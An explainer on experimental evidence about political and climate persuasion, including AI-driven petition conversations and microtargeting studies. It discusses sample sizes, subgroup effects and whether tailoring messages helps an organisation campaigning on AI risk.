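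In an even larger experiment, the most effective intervention depended on the outcome measured. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Provoking negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12.1 points.

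Respondents could also get real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they completed added one tree, up to eight. No intervention increased the number of trees, and four appeared to reduce it. The interventions that most increased belief, policy support and sharing were all among those four.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that survey length may explain the reductions. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and people may set aside only so much time for a survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other interventions appeared to increase planting, though some of the reductions remained. This analysis was exploratory, but it points to a weakness of measuring action inside a survey. Someone who has just spent several minutes writing a letter to a child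 may skip the number task because they want to finish, though they might have planted a tree on another day.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* gives more reason for optimism. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans, while a control group watched a video about tying knots. Respondents could then write to their representative, and the researchers delivered the letters. Respondents could also donate to environmental organisations, using money from the researchers.

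In the control group, 41 percent wrote a letter. Presenting environmental protection as patriotic raised the odds of writing by 27 percent, which would bring the share to about 47 percent. An appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure and sacred raised donations the most, by 7 percent of the maximum amount. These are the best of 17 results, so the winner's curse has probably inflated them. The patriotic appeal was not among the best interventions on the study's broader measures of advocacy, which combined actions with promises.

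Those promises may not predict what people do. In the control group, 65 percent committed to attending a climate march, but only 22 percent reported signing up for a climate newsletter. When Goldwert and colleagues contacted everyone again two weeks later, a quarter responded. The interventions had no detectable effect, though with so few responses the study could have missed one.

The two American megastudies had different results for donations, possibly because of how the researchers chose their messages. Voelkel and colleagues chose the strategies that other researchers cite most. Goldwert and colleagues asked experts for interventions that would get people to act, and several of these described campaigns that had succeeded or asked people to write about what they could do. An AI organisation that wants calls to senators could likewise tell readers about a time when calls changed a senator's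 vote.

A message can also affect action without changing opinions. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports that British people who watched a fictional video about climate change gave about a fifth more to an environmental charity than a control group did. Their support for climate policies and their intentions to act did not detectably change, so a test of opinions alone would have given no reason to use the video. The evidence is fairly weak, because only one of the messages tested raised donations and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

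### Does the most persuasive message get the most signatures?

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using conversations instead of written messages. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI system for about seven minutes. The system tried to persuade most of them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or facial recognition. The control group talked to it about something unrelated, such as recycling. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

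The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between effects on support and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

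Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most, but it produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. Letting the AI choose freely among all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points.

These correlations do not rule out a moderately strong relationship. With 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. Sampling noise in the estimated effects also pulls correlations towards zero. All eight strategies raised signing substantially, so an organisation that had chosen a strategy other than the best one would still have gained most of the available signatures.

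Other results from the same experiments make it more plausible that persuading people really does differ from mobilising them. The versions that people said taught them most also changed opinions most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but they produced no more signatures than the others. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. Someone who already wants safety tests doesn't need another argument for them, but may not have signed anything yet.

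If this holds for AI risk, the organisation may need one text to persuade strangers and another to get supporters to act. Either text is unlikely to match the increases of 12 or 20 points, which came from participants who were paid to spend several minutes talking to a system that could answer their objections.

In some cases survey answers match real choices closely. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) studied Swiss towns that had held referendums on whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. Voters had received a description of each applicant, so the researchers could estimate how much an applicant's origin, education and other characteristics affected the real votes. They also asked survey respondents to judge invented applicants with the same characteristics. The design that matched best showed two applicants side by side, and its estimated effects were on average within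 about 2 percentage points of those in the referendums.

The survey probably succeeded largely because the two tasks were so similar. In both, people read a short description and then said yes or no in private. A survey question about a ballot measure on AI safety would resemble the real vote in much the same way. Calling a senator is less familiar and takes more effort, and the Swiss study gives no evidence that people can predict whether they would do it. The study also compared the effects of applicants' characteristics, not of messages meant to change voters' minds.

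### Why rare actions need large samples

Measuring action directly would avoid the need to guess from opinions, but few people act, and this makes the differences between messages hard to detect. The number of people needed in each group for 80 percent power is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_c(1-p_c) + p_m(1-p_m)\,]}{(p_m - p_c)^2}$$

where $p_c$ is the share who act in the control group and $p_m$ the share who act after reading the message. Suppose a message increases an outcome by a fifth. The table uses the 43 percent who said they would sign a petition in the study by Battiston and colleagues, the 3 percent who signed, and an invented figure for calls to a senator.

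| Outcome | Control group | Message group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says they will sign | 43% | 51.6% | about 530 |
| Signs | 3% | 3.6% | about 13,900 |
| Calls a senator | 0.3% | 0.36% | about 143,000 |

At the $0.75 per respondent that Tappin and Hewitt assumed, testing one message against a control group would cost about $800 if the outcome measured is intentions, $21,000 if it is signatures and $215,000 if it is calls. Detecting a change of one percentage point takes fewer people when the starting rate is 3 percent than when it is 50 percent, because a rare outcome varies less from person to person. But raising the signature rate from 3 to 4 percent means getting a third more signatures, and few messages are likely to achieve that.

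Even if Battiston and colleagues had been able to trace signatures to the statements people read, they would have had trouble detecting an effect. With about 2,650 people in the pessimistic group and 3,304 in the control group, the signing rate would have had to rise from 3 to about 4.4 percent for them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

Researchers often get around this by choosing an easier action. Nearly half of the control group in Goldwert's study made a donation, which makes effects easier to detect than if almost no one had, but they were giving away the researchers' money. Participants may also do what they think the researchers want (a demand effect). Goldwert and colleagues also found that people did less when an opportunity to act came later in the survey. An effect on an easy action inside a survey is better evidence than a promise, but it may still be a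 poor guide to who will take a harder action, such as making a phone call.

The staff can cheaply improve a survey by asking separately about belief, support, priority and intention, and by linking to a real petition directly after the text. Usually too few people will sign to show whether one text works better than another, but the signatures will show roughly how many people follow through.

An organisation with 28,000 email subscribers could test directly which of two texts gets more signatures, at almost no cost. It would send each text to a random half of the list with a link to the petition. If 3 percent signed after one text and 3.6 percent after the other, the test would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Subscribers mostly agree with the organisation already, so the result would not show which text better persuades people who don't. This matters less for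 a petition, because the conversations in the British experiments increased signing mainly among people who already agreed.

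## Do the same messages move different groups by similar amounts?

Separate texts about AI for Republicans and Democrats, or for young and old people, are easiest to justify if the groups respond differently to the same text. Many surveys break opinion down by group, but most show only what each group already thinks.

### Baseline levels and effects

In the invented test, 50 percent of the placebo group supported safety tests, compared with 53 percent of those who read the long-future text. Suppose half the respondents were Republicans and half were Democrats, with these results:

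| Party | Support after the placebo | Support after the long-future text | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| Democrats | 60% | 63% | 3 points |

An ordinary poll would show the 20-point gap in baseline levels. The staff might conclude that the text works better on Democrats, or that Republicans need a different argument, even though the text had the same effect on both. The gap would still be 20 points if they polled only people who had read the text. To measure the text's effect in each party, the staff need a placebo group within that party.

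Battiston and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center report from November 2025 in which Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life but differed over regulation. Both findings describe existing opinions, so they don't show how much a message would change them. An argument for regulation could move the two parties equally, while a frightening story about AI could move one more than the other.

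Rankings have the same limitation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, young people ranked existential risk higher than most other groups did, but they may already have been more worried about extinction. To learn whether a text about extinction changes young people's minds more than other people's, researchers would have to randomly choose who reads it within each age group.

Even with a placebo group, a smaller rise in percentage points doesn't always mean that a group is harder to persuade. Suppose a text persuades one in ten of the people who don't yet support safety tests. Support rises by 5 points in a group that starts at 50 percent, but by only half a point in a group that starts at 95 percent.

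### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that results like those in the table are normal. Groups start from very different opinions, but information moves them in the same direction and by about the same amount, so their opinions before and after a message form parallel lines on a graph. The change is usually small, around five percentage points for a message such as a newspaper article or a video advertisement.

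The claim applies to facts and arguments, but not to group cues, which tell people what positions different groups support. For instance, learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Many real messages contain both information and group cues, and Coppock accepts that the distinction can be blurry. A text that explains how AI could escape human control is mostly information, but adding that a well-known Democrat is worried makes it partly a group cue.

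Coppock's 2021 draft of the book illustrates the claim with one article from the newspaper study he ran with Ekins and Kirby. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for replacing the tax code with a flat tax of 14.5 percent. The 860 respondents from Mechanical Turk rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. In the control group, Republicans rated the flat tax more than a point higher than Democrats did. The article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans (standard error 0.20) and by 0.54 points among Democrats (standard error 0.15).

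Coppock calls this clear evidence of persuasion in parallel, with mild differences in size. Both parties did move towards Paul's position, and the Democrats did so after reading a Republican. But Republicans moved about twice as far. The difference is 0.59 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.25$$

which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 1.08, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Ten days later, 80 percent of the effect remained among Republicans and 58 percent among Democrats, which made the gap wider in relative terms. The article identified Paul as a Republican, and this cue may account for some of the gap. Coppock thinks the arguments did most of the work, because Paul was mainly setting his plan against those of his Republican rivals for the presidency.

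He doesn't claim that effects are exactly equal. He writes that a large enough experiment would find a statistically significant difference between an effect of 3 points on Democrats and one of 5 on Republicans, but that such differences rarely matter politically. They could matter to an organisation deciding whom to send its leaflets to, since at those rates the same number of leaflets would win over two-thirds more people among Republicans. The difference matters less when choosing what the leaflet says, because the same text works in both parties.

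### Do messages backfire?

A message backfires when it pushes people further from the position it argues for. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed the same mixed evidence about the death penalty to supporters and opponents, and reported that both sides became more convinced of what they already believed. But the study had no control group, and it relied on people's own judgments of how far their views had moved. Graham and Coppock later found that people often get the direction of such changes wrong.

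*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) found no backfire in three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, even under conditions where theory made it likely. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects eight details, none of which affects that result. Coppock also cites the book *False Alarm*, in which Porter and Wood tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and found no backfire.

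People often dislike messages they disagree with, which may make backfire seem common. Coppock argues that backfire theorists mistake this dislike for rejection, and that people update their views in response to information whether they like it or not. This is another reason for caution about dial tests. The technology executives' warnings did not convince the conservatives in Engagious' July groups, but could still have made them slightly more worried than they would otherwise have been.

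Messages can backfire, however. In *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers asked people which political issues they cared about most, then used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each person's position. People became more entrenched only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. AI policy is probably not a core issue for most people yet, but it is for some enthusiasts and critics. A message that insults AI enthusiasts might harden their views, while a civil one would probably persuade a few of them or have no effect.

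### Presidential advertisements in 2016

The flat-tax experiment covered one article. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, the survey company YouGov recruited a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Respondents watched campaign ads or a placebo ad for car insurance, then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

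Coppock, Hill and Vavreck kept their questions and methods the same from week to week, which avoids a common problem in comparing studies. If one researcher finds that a message works on Democrats and another finds that a different message fails on Republicans, the difference could come from the messages, the questions or the samples.

The average ad moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction, which was not distinguishable from zero, and ratings of the candidates by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, and ads from candidates about as well as ads from outside groups. Effects were also similar in states with and without close races.

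The effect on voting intentions was 1.1 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, with a standard error of 1.0 and a 95 percent interval from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. This rules out a large difference, such as 10 points. But the average effect was so small that one party could still have responded several times as strongly as the other. The results for ratings of candidates also varied more than the article's title suggests. When Coppock, Hill and Vavreck divided respondents by party and type of state, they estimated that the true effects had a spread of 0.15, three times the average effect, and they rejected the hypothesis that the effects were all equal in a formal test.

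Democrats also responded differently depending on which party an ad favored, which the average gap between parties does not show. Pro-Democratic ads moved their voting intentions by 2.7 points in the intended direction, while pro-Republican ads moved them by 2.3 points in the wrong direction. The second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the 5-point difference between the two is about three standard errors. Republicans showed no such pattern. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight wrong numbers in the article, none of which changes a conclusion, so the general pattern deserves more trust than any single figure.

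This result doesn't refute Coppock's claim about information, because viewers of a campaign ad also learn which side it supports. But it shows why an organisation that wants support from both parties should be careful about using either party's symbols and politicians. Voelkel and colleagues' climate messages, which came from researchers, had similar effects on attitudes in both parties.

### Messengers who resemble their audience

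Campaigns also try to match the messenger to the audience, for instance by sending young canvassers to young voters. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) combined eight experiments on 6,139 people to see whether this helps. Six tested canvassing about transgender rights, immigration or abortion. The other two had Democrats and Republicans talk by video call to reduce hostility between the parties.

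The canvassing experiments randomly assigned canvassers to voters. This matters because canvassers who choose their own streets may go to neighbourhoods where people resemble them, and those people may be easier or harder to persuade for other reasons. Sharing a voter's race added 0.007 standard deviations (95 percent interval about −0.05 to 0.06) to an average effect of about 0.10, although 80 percent of the academics and campaigners in a small survey had expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race. Sharing a gender or being of similar age didn't reliably help either, and the video calls gave similar results.

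Broockman and colleagues calculated that matching would have to add about 0.10 standard deviations to justify its cost to a campaign, an effect well outside the interval for matching on race. Their evidence on matching several traits at once is much weaker, because only 5 percent of the pairs shared race, gender and age. The estimate for voters of colour alone is also imprecise.

These experiments show only that a messenger of similar age doesn't make a message more persuasive, not that old and young people respond to it equally. They also involved conversations, which make people think about the message. According to the theory that Broockman and colleagues draw on, people who think hard judge the arguments and pay less attention to who is making them. Someone glancing at a leaflet about AI may be more influenced by the person pictured on it.

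### How many people it takes to compare two groups

Much of the evidence that messages affect different groups similarly comes from studies that found no statistically significant difference in effects between groups. This is weak evidence unless the study was large, because comparing effects between groups takes far more people than measuring an average effect.

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). An interaction here is a difference between two groups' treatment effects. Suppose $N$ people take part, half read the text and half read the placebo, and answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The estimated average effect is the difference between the two halves' mean answers, so its standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$.

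To compare two equally large parties, researchers subtract one party's effect from the other's. This calculation uses four averages, each from only $N/4$ people:

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The estimated gap between the parties in a message's effect has a standard error twice as large as that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting a gap as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself. Detecting a gap half that large takes 16 times the sample.

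The table applies this to the organisation's present-harm text, which has an average effect of 6 points. Detecting that average with 80 percent power takes about 1,090 people in the text group and the same number in the placebo group. The last row is an invented case of backfire.

| Effect on one party | Effect on the other | Gap | People needed per group to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 4.5 points | 3 points | about 17,400 |
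| 9 points | 3 points | 6 points | about 4,360 |
| 12 points | 0 points | 12 points | about 1,090 |
| 6 points | −6 points | 12 points | about 1,090 |

A study that can only just detect the average effect has about a 10 percent chance of detecting a gap between groups half that size. If it does find a significant gap, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true gap, because only large overestimates reach significance (the winner's curse).

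Gelman treats a gap between groups of half the average effect as a reasonable default for a message whose effect is fairly stable. Some of his readers saw no reason to assume a gap of that size, and he agreed that the factor of 16 depends on it. His 2023 explanation of the rule includes cases where four times the sample, or no increase at all, would be enough. Studies can also need a larger sample than the rule suggests, because few divide people into equal halves. If one group makes up a tenth of the sample, roughly the share of people aged 18 to 24 in a survey of adults, researchers need nearly three times as many respondents as they would with equal groups.

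With 1,000 people per group, the gap between the effects on the two parties in the organisation's test has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Even if the test measured an effect of exactly 6 points in both parties, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −8.8 to 8.8 points. The true effects could therefore be 10 points in one party and 2 in the other.

The staff could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a text works only on Democrats because its 8-point effect among them is statistically significant and its 4-point effect among Republicans isn't. As when they compare two texts, they need to test the difference between the effects, and a 4-point difference is well within what chance could produce.

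Researchers can rule out backfire with far fewer people than they need to show that effects are equal. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes effects that reverse in one group, disappear or only weaken. For an effect of a given size, a reversal produces the widest gap between groups, so it is the easiest to detect. Coppock's evidence is therefore stronger against backfire than for equal effects. A set of moderately large experiments would probably have revealed reversals if they were common, but it could easily miss a message that works 50% better on one party than on the other.

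None of the studies described here is large enough on its own to rule out a gap half as large as its average effect. The canvassing experiments come closest, making it unlikely that sharing a race adds much more than half of the average effect. The advertising study had 34,000 respondents but would have needed roughly half a million to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a party gap as large as its average effect of 0.7 points. It does rule out gaps of more than about 3 points, which probably matters most to a campaign.

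Combining experiments helps reveal a gap between groups if the gap runs in the same direction each time. Coppock's book draws on 23 survey samples, which together would probably reveal a general tendency for one party to respond much more than the other. But if Democrats respond more to one text and Republicans to another, the two gaps cancel out in the average. Researchers need large samples for each text to find such a pattern. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* says that research on digital campaigns often neglects differences between the groups that campaigns target.

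With a pretest, the organisation would need about 6,800 people per group instead of the 17,400 in the table, assuming the gain in precision and the shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues found.

### Messages about AI in three countries

Battiston and colleagues ran the largest test of this question for messages about AI, with 11,418 respondents. On average, the pessimistic statement about jobs raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. They found no significant differences in the effects of the statements they tested between people who placed themselves on the left, in the centre and on the right.

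That is some evidence against very large differences, but the test could easily have missed smaller ones. If each political group made up about a third of the sample, the gap between left and right would have a standard error of about 3 points. The test would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap only if it was more than 8 points, which is larger than the average effect itself. Detecting a gap half as large as the average effect would take around 70,000 respondents. The statement also came from a fictitious politician with no named party, and the same words from a real Democrat or Republican might have divided people more.

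Battiston and colleagues also report no significant differences between countries, but their estimates vary considerably. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.3 points in the United States, 2.7 in Germany and 10.8 in Italy. The gap between Germany and Italy is 8.1 points, with a standard error of about 3, so a direct comparison of those two countries would be statistically significant, although this is the widest of three gaps, for one of nine policy outcomes. The optimistic and balanced statements also produced more favourable views of intervention in Italy than in Germany. All three statements may have worked differently in Italy, or the Italian control group, with which all three were compared, may by chance have contained unusually few people who wanted intervention.

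People's earlier beliefs about AI made a clearer difference. Before showing respondents a statement, Battiston and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs, and used a language model to classify the answers. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to mention job losses as a reason for their view of intervention, mostly among those who had started out optimistic. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had started out pessimistic. Neither statement backfired, since each mainly moved people who had started with the opposite view, and moved them toward its own position. People who already worried about job losses may have had little room to mention them more, or may have learned nothing new from the statement.

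A message can appear to affect a subgroup just by chance. In the petition results, the pessimistic statement had no detectable effect on willingness to sign overall, but raised it by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people not in employment, education or training. Many of these are probably the same people, since most respondents over 65 are likely to be retired. Battiston and colleagues looked at 12 subgroups. If the statement had no effect on anyone and the subgroups were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result. An organisation that wants to recruit pensioners could repeat the test on a new sample of them before paying for a campaign.

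## Is it worth tailoring AI risk messages to different audiences?

A campaigner who tailors gives each audience its own message, expecting each to respond best to a different one. The evidence that messages move different groups by similar amounts seems to count against this. If a message has similar effects on different groups, the message that works best overall is also the best one for each group, so a campaign will gain little by writing a separate message for each.

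### Similar effects, different winners

Tailoring can help even when two messages have the same average effect. Suppose message X raises support for safety tests by 2 points among Republicans and 1 point among Democrats, while message Y raises it by 1 point among Republicans and 2 among Democrats. If the parties are equally large, both messages raise support by 1.5 points on average. Sending X to Republicans and Y to Democrats would raise it by 2 points, a third more than either message alone. Few experiments could detect the 1-point difference between the messages within each party.

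A one-point difference between the parties matters here because the messages also differ by only one point. Real messages differ by small amounts too. The 2020 downballot ads in Hewitt and colleagues' archive had a spread of 0.5 points. Coppock regards the gap between effects of 3 and 5 points as rarely significant in politics, but that gap is four times the spread among those ads.

Even a large difference between groups is no reason to tailor if it is the same for every message. If every text moved Democrats twice as far as Republicans, the same text would come first in both parties. Tailoring helps only when groups rank the messages differently. For two messages and two equally large groups, let $D$ be the first message's average lead over the second, and suppose the lead is $D + \delta$ in one group and $D - \delta$ in the other. When $|\delta|$ is larger than $|D|$, tailoring adds

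$$\text{gain} = \frac{|\delta| - |D|}{2}$$

and otherwise it adds nothing. For X and Y, $D$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 1, so the gain is half a point.

In the organisation's invented test, the present-harm text leads by 3 points on average. Suppose that text raises support by 8 points among Republicans and 4 among Democrats, while the long-future text raises it by 1 and 5. The present-harm text then leads by 7 points among Republicans and trails by 1 among Democrats. Sending everyone the present-harm text would raise support by 6 points on average. Switching Democrats to the long-future text would increase that to only 6.5, even though the two parties respond very differently.

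### The cost of finding each group's best message

When the staff test more drafts, the two parties are more likely to have different best messages, but the staff also have to identify them. Suppose they test ten messages. As in the 2020 downballot races, the average effect is 1.2 points, and the spread is 0.5 points within each party. Effects in the two parties have a correlation of 0.6, so a message that does well with one usually does fairly well with the other. The table shows the expected average effect of sending everyone the message that scored highest overall, and of sending each party the message that scored highest among its own members. It assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 20 on a 0-to-100 scale.

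| People tested per message | Overall winner for everyone | Each party's own winner |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.51 points | 1.48 points |
| 5,000 | 1.78 points | 1.80 points |
| Unlimited | 1.89 points | 1.97 points |

Tailoring does slightly worse in the small test because only 250 people in each party judge each message, so luck has more influence on which message wins. The two approaches perform equally well at about 2,800 people per message, or 28,000 in all. Even with perfect knowledge, tailoring gains only 4 percent. That gain would rise to 13 percent if the parties' rankings of the messages were unrelated.

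### Trials against a single good message

The most direct trial is *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Tappin, Wittenberg and three co-authors. Microtargeting means using data about individuals to decide which message each one sees. In the first stage, more than 23,000 people either watched a video ad for the US Citizenship Act of 2021 or for a universal basic income, or were in a control group that received only basic information. The researchers trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best on which people. In the second stage, more than 5,000 participants either saw the ad the model chose for them, the best ad overall or a random ad, or were in a control group.

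MIT News' *Study*, the university's account of the research, reports that choosing ads by a single trait, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Using more traits, up to four, added no benefit. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

A 70 percent gain is surprisingly large, because under the table's assumptions perfect tailoring would gain only 64 percent even if the parties ranked the ten messages in exactly opposite orders. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or these ads may have differed much more in their effects than the downballot ads did. The second is plausible because Tappin and Hewitt found a much wider spread of effects, relative to the average, in three studies of political videos. The gain also depended on a large first stage,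 whose 23,000 respondents would cost about $17,000 at $0.75 each.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested a cheaper method. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion and party. Everyone except a control group then read a 200-word argument by GPT-4 on one of four issues. The argument was either generic, tailored to between one and nine of the reader's own traits, or tailored to traits the reader didn't have. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with the control group, which read nothing.

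| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Correct tailoring did significantly worse than the generic message on China and NATO, and no better on the other two issues. The average difference was −1.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of about −3.6 to 0.9 inferred from the P value, so this kind of tailoring is unlikely to add more than a point over a generic message. Messages tailored to nine traits did no better than messages tailored to one.

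The method probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Tappin's team chose among ads they had already tested on similar people, while GPT-4 had to guess from a list of traits what would appeal to someone. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes. A staff member writing a leaflet "for conservatives" would also have to guess, much as GPT-4 did.

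In the largest study, 76,977 British adults talked to AI systems about 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the systems the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. AI told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29. Moral reframing (arguing from values the listener already holds) was less persuasive than the basic instruction.

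Personalising a message clearly helps, but much less than improving its content. Tailoring might add more to a leaflet than to a conversation with an AI system, because people can tell any such system what worries them and it can adapt without having their data in advance.

Two other experiments found no clear average benefit from tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports effects of 2.5 to 4 points for AI-written messages, but no demonstrable advantage for customised messages over a single generic one. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used a model to choose among five ads against Joe Biden. There was some effect in particular groups, but on average the chosen ads did not do significantly better than randomly assigned ones, which should be easier to beat than the best ad.

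In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) asked a representative British sample to choose between messages built from interchangeable parts, such as an opening about energy security and a promise of tax incentives. They used those choices to assemble one message with broad appeal and to train a model to assemble a different message for each person. The broad message raised support for net zero policies from 42 to 52 percent and beat the individual messages overall. The individual messages did better only among people who already supported climate action.

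Sorace and colleagues also found that the drop in support from messages people were predicted to dislike was larger than the rise from messages they were predicted to like. If the same is true of AI, tailoring may be more useful to opponents of safety tests than to the organisation. But the researchers used people's choices between messages to predict which ones they would like. Tailoring might have worked better with a model trained on changes in opinion, like the one Tappin's team used.

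### Does matching a message to its reader work?

Psychologists report more encouraging results. A meta-analysis of 702 experimental tests by Joyal-Desmarais and co-authors (2022) found that messages matched to people's motivations were more persuasive on average. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that political ads matched to the reader's personality had a small but consistent advantage across four studies. Its simulation suggests that matched ads would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. Personality-matched ads kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting, according to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025).

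The simulation counts someone as persuaded if their rating of the ad's persuasiveness crosses the midpoint of a five-point scale, so the 2,490 people would not necessarily have changed their minds. Readers may just prefer the style of an ad that suits them, and people's ratings of a message are an uncertain guide to its effect.

Some of this research also compares a matched message with a mismatched one. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people were willing to donate more to politicians whose messages fitted their ideology. People who were one standard deviation more liberal were willing to give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones. This result doesn't show whether a matched message works better than one written for everyone.

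That is what happened with the NATO messages in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. The generic message beat the correctly tailored ones by 2.8 points, even though those beat the wrongly tailored ones by 4.7. The second result on its own would look like strong evidence for tailoring. To decide whether to tailor, an organisation has to compare tailored messages with the best single message it could otherwise use. Matching research can still suggest drafts worth testing, and the meta-analysis gives good reason to think that some matches matter.

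Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaigners expect too much from personalisation, because its effects are far smaller than the differences between ads. He thinks campaign staff often mistake what works on people like themselves for what works on everyone else. If so, they are poorly placed to write for an audience unlike themselves, and may gain more from testing a few more drafts on everyone than from tailoring.

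### Coppock's critics

In *Conversation among critics*, five political scientists discussed the limits of Coppock's research. Coppock tested general messages rather than targeted ones, so Druckman asked how often communicators still send everyone the same message. Eunji Kim added that most political messages contain group cues, which Coppock sets aside. Both objections limit what we can conclude from his evidence about real campaigns, but neither is evidence that tailoring works.

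John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if Democrats move two or three times as far as Republicans. Coppock doesn't claim that effects are exactly equal. The difference Sides describes would matter for tailoring only if it varied from message to message.

Sides also pointed to Gallup polls in which the parties have moved apart on many issues outside the survey. Andrew Little replied that Republicans and Democrats may have seen different information. If so, that is a reason to get the same information to both parties. Coppock's 2019 book draft gives an example of opinions moving together. Support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 groups that Pew tracked between 2001 and 2017, by about 2.1 points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans.

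Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue more generally that behavioural scientists should not rely on averages, but should expect effects to vary between people and circumstances and design studies to learn how. This is a good reason to look for differences between audiences, but also to distrust a rule such as "talk to young men about jobs" if it is based on one survey, because the pattern may change with the wording or the news.

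### Segments of the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and his co-authors, gives the best-known advice on audiences for AI risk messages. It recommends two segments as particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and worry about their jobs. "World Guardians" are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive, and are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

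The segments come from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents marked where they stood between the two opposing statements in each of 15 pairs, and software sorted them into 20 segments by their answers. The researchers picked out five segments whose members tended to take civic action and were either concerned about AI or believed it threatened their jobs, then concentrated on these two. They did not report how any message affected either segment. The ranking of 18 messages came from a separate American survey in October.

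The segments are therefore useful for deciding whom to contact. People who already worry about AI and often sign petitions are a sensible audience for a petition. But how worried they already are doesn't show which text would move them most. World Guardians, for example, may have thought about future generations so often that they would learn nothing new from the long-future text, even though it seems the obvious one to send them.

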